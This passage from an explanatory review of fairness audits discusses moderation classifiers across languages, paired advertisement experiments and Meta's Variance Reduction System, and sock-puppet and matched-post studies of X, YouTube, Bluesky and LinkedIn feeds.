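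The second prompt gave the general-purpose models definitions, along with an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the first prompt did not mention it. This difference may explain some of the poor agreement under the first prompt and some of the improvement under the second. A platform could supply such information about authors only if it knew, or guessed, which of its users were Black or gay.

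Chance and Chang argue that a platform can correct a system only if the prompt includes the platform's policy, and that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard cannot be steered this way. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues list Llama Guard among the models that accept a policy as a prompt, so the claim is doubtful for that system. WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The results are a reason to test any replacement for Perspective before adopting it, but GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

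### Languages other than English

Perspective covered 18 languages, but its scores were too low in some and too high in others. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite a 2025 study in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A platform that used one threshold across languages could easily leave up abuse in Hindi while removing harmless posts in German. German text is plentiful online, so a shortage of data is not the only cause of such errors.

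Most tests also use posts that researchers selected because they were likely to be hateful. *HateDay* (2024) instead uses 240,000 tweets chosen at random from everything posted on September 21, 2022. The tweets are split into 12 sets of 20,000, covering eight languages and four countries. The amount and type of hate varied significantly between the sets. Sampling countries separately matters because a classifier may work well for a language's speakers in one country and badly for those in another.

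Shutting down Perspective could widen the differences between languages. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages, and its developers warn that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Large language models can process many more languages, but they do not necessarily recognise the insults, jokes and reclaimed slurs in each. The audits of commercial services and of reclaimed slurs used only English. There is research on hate speech in other languages, including the Tamil studies mentioned earlier, but much of it reuses the same datasets.

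None of these tests provides an error rate for smaller languages such as Hakka or Sámi. A platform whose users speak these languages can apply a model whose errors nobody has measured, or leave abuse in place until someone reports it. Testing the model first would require labelled posts and people who know the language well enough to judge them, and smaller languages have fewer of both.

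## Experiments with paired advertisements

Researchers can run advertising experiments on a live platform because anyone can buy an ad and the platform reports roughly who saw it. Tests of moderation software, by contrast, use posts that no real audience will see. The advertising experiments test how the platform delivers ads, not how advertisers choose their audiences.

### The auction

Whenever Facebook or Instagram has room to show a user an advertisement, their owner, Meta, runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

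total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a forecast of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the ad's text and images are. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta decides how much of it to bid for each user. Meta does not tell advertisers the bids or the forecasts.

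Suppose a landlord's advertisement has a bid of $2 and a quality score worth $0.01. If Meta estimates that one user has a 3% chance of clicking, the advertisement's total value for that user is $2 × 0.03 + $0.01 = $0.07. For another user with a 2% chance, it is $0.05. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.06 for both users, only the first user will see the landlord's advertisement. A difference of one percentage point in the estimates is enough to change who sees it, because the winner of each auction gets the whole space.

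Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, describe three ways ad delivery can become skewed even when the advertiser has chosen a balanced audience. One is through predictions of relevance, which may rely on stereotypes or old patterns. For example, if estate agents used to advertise mainly to white users, those users will have more recorded clicks, and the software may predict little interest from Black users who never had the chance to click.

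Competition between advertisers can have the same effect even when the forecasts are equal. Suppose both users have a 3% chance of clicking on the landlord's advertisement, so it is worth $0.07 for each of them. If a cosmetics company is keen to reach the second user and its advertisement is worth $0.08 for her, the landlord's advertisement still reaches only the first user.

Finally, groups may actually respond at different rates. An accurate forecast will then favour the group that clicks more, and the advertiser will get fewer clicks if the ad is delivered equally. Better forecasts would therefore correct stereotypes but would not remove the other two causes.

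The advertiser's goal can also affect who is shown an advertisement. In a Google campaign that Corpus and Koenecke studied, men who saw the advertisement were more likely than women to click on it, but women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. Software set to maximise clicks could therefore favour men, or women if set to maximise use of the website.

### From single advertisements to pairs

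Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of names and arrest advertisements provided the first well-known evidence of racial skew in online advertising. It did not establish whether the advertisers, Google's software or the public's past clicks caused the skew.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it. According to Corpus and Koenecke, this happened because other advertisers were also competing to reach women, which made it more expensive to show them ads. This could happen even if the platform did not treat women as uninterested in science.

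Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) introduced the method that later audits use. They ran two advertisements on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compared who saw each. Bodybuilding advertisements reached an audience that was over 80% male. Job and housing advertisements also reached audiences skewed by race and gender, even when the target audience was balanced.

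The second advertisement serves as a control. If a single advertisement reaches an audience that is 60% white, the reason may be that more white users were online that day or that other advertisers were paying more to reach Black users. Both conditions would also affect a second advertisement running at the same time, so a difference between the two audiences must come from how the platform responds to the advertisements' content. A paired test will miss any bias that affects both advertisements equally.

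### Two colleges, one audience

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used the method to compare for-profit and public colleges in the United States. Black people make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have also been accused of targeting racial minorities in recruitment, and studies have found that their students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. If Meta's software had learned from this history, it might show advertisements for for-profit colleges to more Black users without being told to.

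The researchers chose colleges that would seem to offer similar opportunities. All had online, part-time degrees, so distance from the campus mattered little, and most admitted at least half of their applicants. Each had at least 5,000 students and advertised actively on Meta, which gave the platform enough data to form a view of it. This left three pairs:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
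|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

Meta does not let advertisers target users by race, and it does not tell them the race of the people who saw an advertisement, but it does report viewers' locations by television market. Imana and colleagues therefore used North Carolina's voter file to build audiences of 15,000 Black voters from one set of markets and 15,000 white voters from another. If the Black voters came from the Raleigh area and the white voters from the Charlotte area, for example, the researchers counted a view in Raleigh as a view by a Black user and ignored views outside both areas. They then repeated each test with the areas reversed, in case the software was responding to location.

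In the first round, the advertisements had similar headlines and showed either the campus or the college's logo, with no faces. Both advertisements in a pair ran for the same 24 hours, each with a $50 budget. Imana and colleagues subtracted the percentage of Black viewers for the public college from the percentage for the for-profit college. At least 1,500 people saw each advertisement, enough to make a difference of about 3 percentage points statistically significant.

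In all six tests, the for-profit college's advertisement reached a higher percentage of Black users. The difference was significant in five, even after a correction for multiple testing. The exception was one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair with the smallest gap in Black enrolment.

The researchers then used advertisements like those the colleges run themselves. The for-profit colleges showed Black faces more often and the public colleges showed white faces more often, so the test advertisements did the same. The racial difference in audience between the Strayer and Colorado State advertisements rose from 7 to 11 percentage points, and the difference was now significant for all three pairs. This increase began with the colleges' choice of pictures, which affected whom the software showed the advertisements to.

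The last round paired advertisements for three private universities, DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, with advertisements for public universities. All three had previously drawn legal scrutiny for their recruitment or marketing. Each private university's advertisement had a higher percentage of Black viewers than its public counterpart, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. For DeVry, 52% of viewers were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. Ad delivery can therefore disadvantage Black users by showing them more of some advertisements as well as fewer of others.

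These experiments are good evidence that the platform's software causes a racial difference in delivery, but they do not show why. Users may recognise the colleges' names, and Black users may be more likely to click on an advertisement for Strayer. Meta's forecast of clicks would then be accurate, but Meta would still have chosen to deliver advertisements according to that forecast. Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, an unequal outcome can amount to discrimination whatever its cause, and the company then has to justify it. The size of the difference is harder to generalise, because the researchers chose colleges for their very different enrolment.

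### When researchers can only observe

Researchers who do not control the advertisements find it much harder to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analysed over 110,000 advertisements that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections. They compared populist parties with other parties, using advertisements that did not target either gender.

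They measured the male share of viewers minus the female share. After they controlled for features such as sentiment, images, timing, age targeting and country, this difference was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties' advertisements. That means the male share itself was about 3 points higher (for example, 53% instead of 50%), although the abstract describes it as 6 points higher.

The study covers real campaigns in 25 countries, a far wider range than three pairs of colleges. But Bär and colleagues had no data on whether a party had targeted users by interest, behaviour or location. A party that aimed its advertisements at football fans would reach more men even if Meta's software added no skew. They therefore make no causal claim about algorithmic bias. A paired experiment could have tested for such bias, but Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in October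 2025.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Evidence from earlier audits supported legal action in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government accused Meta in June 2022 of discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin in how it delivered housing advertisements. Meta settled within a week, paying $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and agreeing to change how it delivers housing advertisements.

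Meta launched the resulting Variance Reduction System in January 2023. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect how advertisements are distributed between groups, even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or zip code. The system is designed to make the audience that sees an advertisement resemble the audience that was eligible to see it.

#### The formula

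The benchmark comes from the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the advertisements this audience saw during that time, which is called the eligible ratio. A group whose members use the platform less therefore has a smaller share. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of the advertisement in question. For each advertisement, Meta then calculates:

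variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This is not the variance used in statistics. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men account for 40% of the views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This means 10% of all views would have to move from women to men to match the benchmark.

For race, the formula uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta estimates each user's group from surname and zip code. Asian and Native American users both count as "other", so the formula cannot detect a difference between them. It also omits language, as well as religion and disability, which were both in the government's complaint. Corpus and Koenecke cite a California campaign for food benefits that reached too few Spanish speakers, which balancing views by race would not necessarily have corrected.

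The formula can also understate harm to a small group. Suppose the eligible ratios are 10% for Black users, 20% for Hispanic users, 60% for white users and 10% for others. If the platform shows no Black users the advertisement and gives their views to white users, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, the same as in the example of men and women. Total exclusion of a small minority thus gets the same score as a moderate imbalance between two large groups. A variance of exactly 10% also meets the looser of the settlement's two standards.

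#### How the system adjusts the auction

After enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system measures the advertisement's variance. A machine-learning model then uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of each potential viewer to raise or lower the bid for that viewer. The model does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Meta repeats the measurement as the campaign continues.

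In the landlord's case, the system could multiply the bid for the second user by 1.3. The total value would rise from $0.05 to 2 × 1.3 × 0.02 + 0.01 = $0.062, which beats the rival's $0.06, so both users would see the advertisement. It could instead multiply the bid for the first user by 0.8. The total value would fall from $0.07 to $0.058, below the rival's $0.06, so neither user would see the advertisement. Both adjustments make the outcome equal, but the second does so by levelling down, which means the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

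#### The targets

The settlement requires only a minimum percentage of housing advertisements to have a variance of no more than 10%, and a lower percentage to have a variance of no more than 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with Meta's results for January to April 2024. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays as the outside reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. Each cell gives the target, then the result, in per cent.

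| Variance | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with over 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2 / 94.2 | 91.7 / 95.5 |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3 / 84.2 | 84.5 / 87.5 |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1 / 81.4 | 81.0 / 82.9 |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8 / 59.5 | 61.0 / 64.3 |

Meta met every target, but by only 1 to 3 percentage points for race. Among advertisements with at least 300 views, almost one in five still had a racial variance above 10%.

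Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures as Meta. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results depended on the confidence threshold the software used to assign people to racial groups. But it ran no advertisements of its own and received no information about costs. Its figures also include no comparison with delivery before the system existed, so they show that Meta complied but not how much difference the system made.

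### The outside evaluation

Imana and colleagues measured that difference in 2025 by running the same advertisement with and without the system. They could not use a real housing advertisement, because Meta requires advertisers to declare these and can reject any that are undeclared. Instead they used six advertisements on other subjects (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service) and declared one copy of each as housing. As far as outsiders can tell from Meta's public statements, this label turns the system on.

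Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and an audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender. The six advertisements were each tested separately for race and gender, on three audiences each time, which made 36 pairs. The two copies in each pair went to separate but similar audiences so that they would not compete with each other. This control is slightly weaker than the one in the study of colleges, because other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other.

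Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system made less difference to the gender variance, because even without it that variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

These results depend on an estimated benchmark, because outsiders do not know the eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues instead used the average delivery of the copies that ran with the system, which was 42% Black and 58% white. Unsurprisingly, those copies were close to their own average. The test shows that the system made the audiences for very different advertisements, such as those for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women, more similar. It could not have detected an error that shifted all of those audiences away from the eligible ratio.

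#### Fewer people at a higher price

On average, advertisements under the system reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The advertiser bears this cost because Meta changes the bids within a fixed budget. Landlords therefore get fewer enquiries for the same money, and people looking for a home see fewer advertisements.

To find out which groups lost viewers, Imana and colleagues examined the hair-product advertisement. The system showed it to fewer Black users and fewer women, as one would expect for an advertisement that otherwise goes mainly to Black women. The other group also lost viewers in all three comparisons by gender and in one of the three by race. In another comparison by race, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number.

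This is evidence that levelling down happens, but it comes from one product and six small campaigns. The system took a few hours to have an effect, so results over a day may differ from results over a month. Repeating the test with an advertisement that normally reaches disproportionately few Black users would be more informative, because it would show whether the system helps them or only takes views away from others.

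#### Jobs and credit

The settlement covers only housing, but Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States by October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company could not wait for the industry to agree on an approach when housing, jobs and credit were at stake.

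When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of the audience. When they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55–60%, not much lower than the 60–65% without the system, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job and credit advertisements, and may well have applied the system less strictly to them. A test of one advertisement on three audiences cannot show how the system treats job advertisements in general, but it gives no sign that the system works as well where it is voluntary as where it is compulsory.

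The extension did not cover education. Tests of college advertisements between April 2023 and April 2024, when the system was already operating for housing, still showed a racial difference.

### What the targets fail to count

Part of the problem is that the settlement counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for a home that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each account for half of the views, so if the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman know about the home. Counting each viewer once would avoid this.

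The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. Up to 19% of advertisements with over 1,000 views may exceed the 10% limit for race, so Meta could exempt the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data on spending and views, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. They do not claim that Meta has used this loophole. Setting separate targets for small and large campaigns would easily close it.

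An adjustment can thus meet a target while doing little for the people it is meant to help. Requiring that the total number of people reached not fall would rule out the clearest cases of levelling down. Imana and colleagues also suggest that Meta could share the cost with advertisers.

### After court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to a January 2023 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether the system is still in use. Public information had become sparse well before that date. A December 2023 update on Austin's page included a promise to post the reviewer's reports on an ongoing basis, but the page had no later update by mid-July 2026. In December 2025, the department's page on the case listed no report after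 the fifth, which Guidehouse issued in October 2024 and updated in December 2024.

Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still requires advertisers to declare advertisements for housing, jobs and financial services, and still prevents them from choosing an audience by gender or zip code. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded the declaration requirement as still in force on July 9, after the oversight was due to end. But these rules limit what advertisers may select, so they could continue unchanged even if Meta had switched off the system that corrects its own choices.

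Repeating the 2025 paired experiment could help show whether declaring an advertisement as housing still changes who sees it. The 72 advertisements in that evaluation had a combined budget of $1,440.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person, so fairer delivery does not have to reduce reach as Meta's system does.

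Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, however, because some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers also do not know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta bars advertisers of homes, jobs or financial services from targeting even by gender. Only Meta could split the budget in these areas, where discrimination matters most. The technical obstacles seem small, because Meta already estimates users' race for its own system and offers tools that divide advertisers' budgets automatically.

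Platforms could also rely less on predicted relevance. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide from the advocacy group Upturn, recommends asking users which advertisements for economic opportunities they want and acting on the answers. Users who said they were looking for a flat would then see housing advertisements regardless of what the software had inferred about them.

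#### A trial with users of unknown gender

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real Google Search campaign. A US state agency was advertising a website with advice and grants for people starting businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. Although gender was the test case, the trial also dealt with a problem that directly affects minority users. Google has no gender label for some people, so an advertiser who splits a budget between men and women excludes them. These people are more likely to be non-binary or to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income.

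Google allows advertisers to target users of unknown gender only together with men or with women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore split the budget equally between men and women, and alternated between grouping the unknown users with the men and grouping them with the women. They did this for two campaigns, one designed to get clicks and the other to get people to use the website. The table shows men's share of the views by people whose gender was known.

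| Campaign | Original, all users | One gender only | One gender plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Use of the website | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Targeting one gender at a time brought the click campaign closer to equality but made the other campaign favour men. Including unknown users brought the other campaign close to 50% but barely changed the click campaign, where the drop of 0.3 points was well within the margin of error. Corpus and Koenecke describe the approach as a useful middle ground, which is true of its cost but overstates its effect on who saw the click campaign. The original campaigns also ran for 31 weeks in 2024 and the split ones for six weeks in early 2025, so other changes may have affected the results.

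An equal budget did not produce an equal audience because prices differed. In the click campaigns that each targeted one gender, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the views, which implies that a view by a woman cost about 10% more. At those prices, the agency would have had to spend about 52% of the money on ads aimed at women to get equal views. An advertiser who wants equal views therefore needs to keep adjusting the split as prices change.

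Splitting also made the campaigns more expensive. The cost per 1,000 views was lowest when the agency targeted everyone and highest when it targeted one gender at a time, with the mixed arrangement in between. Splitting can therefore cost more than leaving delivery alone, even though Imana and colleagues found it cheaper than Meta's system. For a public agency with a fixed budget, more equal delivery may mean that fewer people hear about a grant.

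The trial included users of unknown gender in the audience but left them out of its measure of fairness, because the agency's goal covered only men and women. Meta's formula for gender also excludes views by these users. If either platform stopped showing these advertisements to people without a gender label, many of whom may be non-binary, its score for gender balance might not change.

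## Experiments on live feeds, search and images

Researchers can test ad delivery with paired advertisements because anyone can buy the same audience twice. To test how a feed treats unpaid posts, whose placement isn't for sale, they have to provide either their own readers or their own writers.

Researchers can test whether some users get worse search results or see more abuse by creating sock-puppet accounts that differ in one trait, having them all behave alike, and recording what the platform shows each one. To test whether some creators get less reach, they can publish the same post under different authors and compare how many people see it.

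Both designs are hard to carry out. People who differ in a trait usually behave differently too, and behaviour strongly affects what feeds show. Two people who post the same text usually differ in how many followers they have and how well their past posts did. Readers also see the author's name, so a post by someone with a Muslim name may do badly because the ranking system scored it low, because readers ignored it, or because the system learned from readers who ignored earlier posts.

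### Language-model agents on X

Most earlier sock puppet accounts followed a fixed script, such as watching a set list of videos. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, run the accounts instead. They wrote 14 personas, taking age, gender, race, education and home city from US census data and political views from nine types described by the Pew Research Center. For each post in the feed, GPT-4o received the persona and the post, then chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

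Each persona had four groups of accounts. In the baseline group, the age, gender and location visible to X matched the persona's. In each of the other three, the researchers changed either age, through the birth date given at registration, gender, through the display name, or location, through the US state of the account's IP address. The persona prompt stayed the same, so an account with a 70-year-old's birth date could still behave like a 35-year-old.

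The accounts browsed X from November 5 to 28, 2024, during and after the US presidential election. They had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows the newest posts first. The plan was for 1,120 accounts, 20 in each group, but X's verification checks stopped 294 of them at registration. The remaining 826, about 15 per group, recorded over 200,000 exposures, each being one post shown to one account.

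#### The causal quantity

Morosini and colleagues define the effect of a visible attribute as a difference between two expected outcomes:

effect = expected outcome with the changed attribute − expected outcome with the original attribute, for the same behaviour

An ordinary comparison of younger and older users would mix X's response to age with its response to what older people like and read. In this experiment, the difference can come only from the attribute and X's response to it, including any later feedback between the feed and the account.

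The outcome is the percentage of For You posts of a certain kind minus the percentage of Following posts of that kind. For example, if a persona's accounts show an age of 25, and 6% of their For You posts and 4% of their Following posts are toxic, their outcome is 2 percentage points. If accounts with the same prompt but an age of 55 get 7% and 4%, their outcome is 3 points, so the effect of the older age is 1 point.

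#### Results

Averaged over all personas, changing the attributes made little difference. The researchers tested three attributes (age, gender and how urban the persona's state was) on six kinds of post, for 18 effects in total. Showing an older age raised the outcome for toxic posts by 0.8 points, and showing a more urban state lowered it for polarising posts by 1.6 points, but neither effect remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Gender had no significant effect for any kind of post.

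An average near zero can hide opposite effects. When the researchers estimated each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. Joint tests for each of the six kinds of post also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The same change could bring one persona more left-leaning posts and another fewer.

An average effect can hide worse treatment of small groups. If a platform treated two of the 14 personas worse by 7 points and the other 12 no differently, the average effect would be only 1 point, and an audit could easily miss it. The evidence that X responds differently to different personas is stronger than the evidence about any particular persona. With about 15 accounts per group, the individual estimates are imprecise, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The outcomes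 also overlap, since every right-leaning post is also a political one, so the 26 significant effects are not independent.

The algorithmic For You feed contained 39% more toxic posts than the Following feed, where 3.9% of posts were toxic. It also contained 32% more polarising posts, meaning those that set groups against each other in a moral conflict. The researchers did not report which groups these posts attacked, so the increase does not show that minority users saw more abuse of their own group. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, which may be biased, so some of the "toxic" posts may have been harmless ones by or about minority users.

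#### Race stayed fixed

The experiment did not vary race, since each persona kept the same race in all four groups. Eight personas were white and non-Hispanic, two were white and Hispanic, two were Black, one was Asian and one was American Indian. Comparing the Black personas' feeds with the white personas' feeds would not isolate the effect of race, because the personas also differed in other ways. For example, both Black personas had a bachelor's degree, while the two white personas with the same political type had not been to college.

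The agents also behaved oddly, opening the replies to 57% of posts and following only 13 authors in over 243,000 decisions, partly because the prompt told them to react to at least one post in five. The groups can still be compared because they all behaved in much the same way, but X may respond differently to real people with years of activity on the platform. X has also replaced its recommendation system since 2024.

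### Kyrgyz children on YouTube

*Empire Amplifier* began with families' worry that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Ethnic Kyrgyz people are the majority in Kyrgyzstan, but Russian has had more prestige there since Soviet times and has far more speakers worldwide. Kyrgyz speakers therefore count as a minority on the platform in the sense that they have less power.

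The researchers had earlier spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families, who had 46 children in total, in the capital, Bishkek. They saw children watching 74 videos, 70 of which were in Russian. The American and Kyrgyz researchers, their Kyrgyz assistants and the families then decided together what to test. The sock puppets ran on computers in Kyrgyzstan, and students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos collected.

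#### Homepage and search

New users in Bishkek got about as many Russian as Kyrgyz videos on the YouTube homepage. The results were similar in Kochkor, a village in a region where 99.2% of people are ethnically Kyrgyz and 0.06% are native Russian speakers. The recommendations therefore did not adapt to the local language.

For the search test, the researchers took 59 terms popular with children and 85 popular with adults from Google Trends, which shows what people search for. They ran 432 searches, entering each term in its original form, in Russian and in Kyrgyz, and recorded the top ten results for each. They did not analyse which language came first within the top ten.

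In their original form, the children's terms produced mostly Russian results, which is unsurprising because 71% of them were in Russian, compared with 31% of the adults' terms. When the researchers compared equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz searches, the children's topics still returned more Russian videos and fewer Kyrgyz ones than the adults' topics.

YouTube searches for words that exist only in Kyrgyz returned more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language, so YouTube could find them. But for words that look the same in Kyrgyz and Russian, such as the Cyrillic spellings of "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", the odds of a Russian result were almost five times the odds of a Kyrgyz one, even though each browser listed Kyrgyz as its preferred language. Many of these words are names from international pop culture, which children are especially likely to search for.

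#### Browsing after watching Kyrgyz cartoons

In another test, each account built up a history by watching ten videos of one type (for children or adults, in Kyrgyz or Russian), then moved through eight steps of recommendations. Accounts that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations throughout, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos started with more Kyrgyz recommendations than any other kind, but by the eighth step, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

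This is good evidence that YouTube served Kyrgyz-speaking children less well than the other groups, because the benchmark is what each account had chosen to watch. It supports the parents' specific fear less directly, since the videos that overtook the Kyrgyz ones were not Russian. *Empire Amplifier* also reports that these children would see fewer Kyrgyz videos than a new user, but this compares their recommendations during browsing with a new user's homepage.

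The researchers argue that a lack of Kyrgyz videos cannot explain the result, because two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours for children. That is enough for one child, but the algorithm could still favour whatever is most plentiful or most watched. The audit could not identify the mechanism.

One remedy that worked in the test was to have an account watch ten Kyrgyz videos for adults and then ten for children, simulating a parent handing a phone to a child. Kyrgyz recommendations then outnumbered both Russian and English ones at all eight steps. But many of the most frequent suggestions were films, which may not hold a small child's attention for long.

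The findings may not apply to today's YouTube, since the search terms date from May 2023, or to other countries. When the researchers tried the same audit in Algeria, they expected French to dominate, but YouTube mostly recommended Quran recitations. They could not interpret this result without knowing more about local concerns.

### Identical posts on Bluesky

Reach is harder to test than recommendations, because researchers would have to publish posts and wait for strangers to react. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, avoided this by finding posts with identical text that different people had already published. They used Bluesky, a social network where anyone can build a feed with its own ranking algorithm and offer it to other users.

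From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 public feeds about every ten minutes. They then looked for sets of posts by different authors that had identical text and appeared within two hours of each other. All the posts in a set competed for a place in the same feed at the same time. They found 64,853 sets in 250 feeds, mostly news and sports headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

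In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. Wang and Singhal measured exposure as 1 divided by the post's rank, so second place counts as 0.5, and they counted posts outside the top 50 as 0. If a feed had not shown any of an author's posts earlier in the study, that author's copy got 0.061 less exposure than the others in its set. A post in 16th place gets about that much exposure in total.

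When a newcomer to the feed competed with an author whose posts the feed had shown before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even newcomers with more followers than their rivals ranked lower 74% of the time. None of the 304 post features the researchers tested, such as images and hashtags, had a significant effect.

The matching rules out the text, the feed and the time of day as explanations, which most studies of reach cannot do. But Wang and Singhal did not randomly assign authors' histories. For example, some feeds may accept posts only from approved accounts, so an unapproved author would have no history and no exposure, without either causing the other. They acknowledge that most of the algorithms are hidden and that other differences between authors could explain the result.

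The study has no data on whether authors belonged to a minority, so it does not show bias against minority users. But it suggests how an existing disadvantage could last. If a feed had shown fewer Black authors in the past, a penalty for newcomers would fall on Black authors more often, even if the feed treated every newcomer alike. This would resemble the feedback in the simulations described earlier, but on a live network with many independent algorithms.

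### Posing as men on LinkedIn

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing the gender on their profiles to find out whether more people would see their posts. The tests concern women as a group, but they are the best-known attempt to vary a creator's identity on a live feed, and at least one participant also considered race.

*Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes a woman who changed her name from Lucy to Luke for 24 hours and reported that her posts' impressions rose 818% compared with the previous seven days. Another woman changed only her gender setting and reported reaching 220% more people. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to her profile now registering her as a Black man. According to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, many other women posted that they had become more visible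 after hiding their gender or presenting as masculine.

These before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence, because a post's reach varies so much anyway. Suppose a woman's posts usually get 1,000 views, but last week they got only 300. That drop may well prompt her to try the experiment. If her views then return to normal, she will record an increase of 233%, whatever gender she has chosen. People with dramatic results are also more likely to post about them.

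Some participants changed several things at once. Megan Cornish reported a 399% increase after a week as a man on LinkedIn, but according to The Independent, she had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in more "agentic" language, a style associated with men. The new wording, or something else, may have caused the increase.

In a better-designed test, two women and two men posted the same text at the same time, which removed differences in timing. The women had over 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts got much more engagement and reach. However, four people can differ in many ways besides gender, including how active their followers are.

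#### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that the company's algorithms do not use age, race or gender to determine how visible a post is. They use signals such as a person's position, industry, network and activity. Jain also argued that side-by-side comparisons are unreliable because the amount of content on LinkedIn keeps growing.

The reply is plausible, but a system that relies on position and network could still favour men without using gender because, as Hinchliffe points out, men have an advantage in the business world. A profile swap could not detect this bias, since a woman who changes her gender setting keeps the same job and contacts. Even a large, well-run swap test that found no effect would show only that LinkedIn doesn't respond to the stated gender.

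No such test appears to have followed. It would need many volunteers, each appearing as a man in randomly chosen weeks, with no announcement that might attract attention. It would also need new data, because LinkedIn has changed its system. Hutchinson (November 2026) reported in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that a new model helps choose posts from people a user does not follow. The model relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a text. If those texts include profiles, wording such as Cornish's could now matter more than a gender setting.

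### Twitter's image crops

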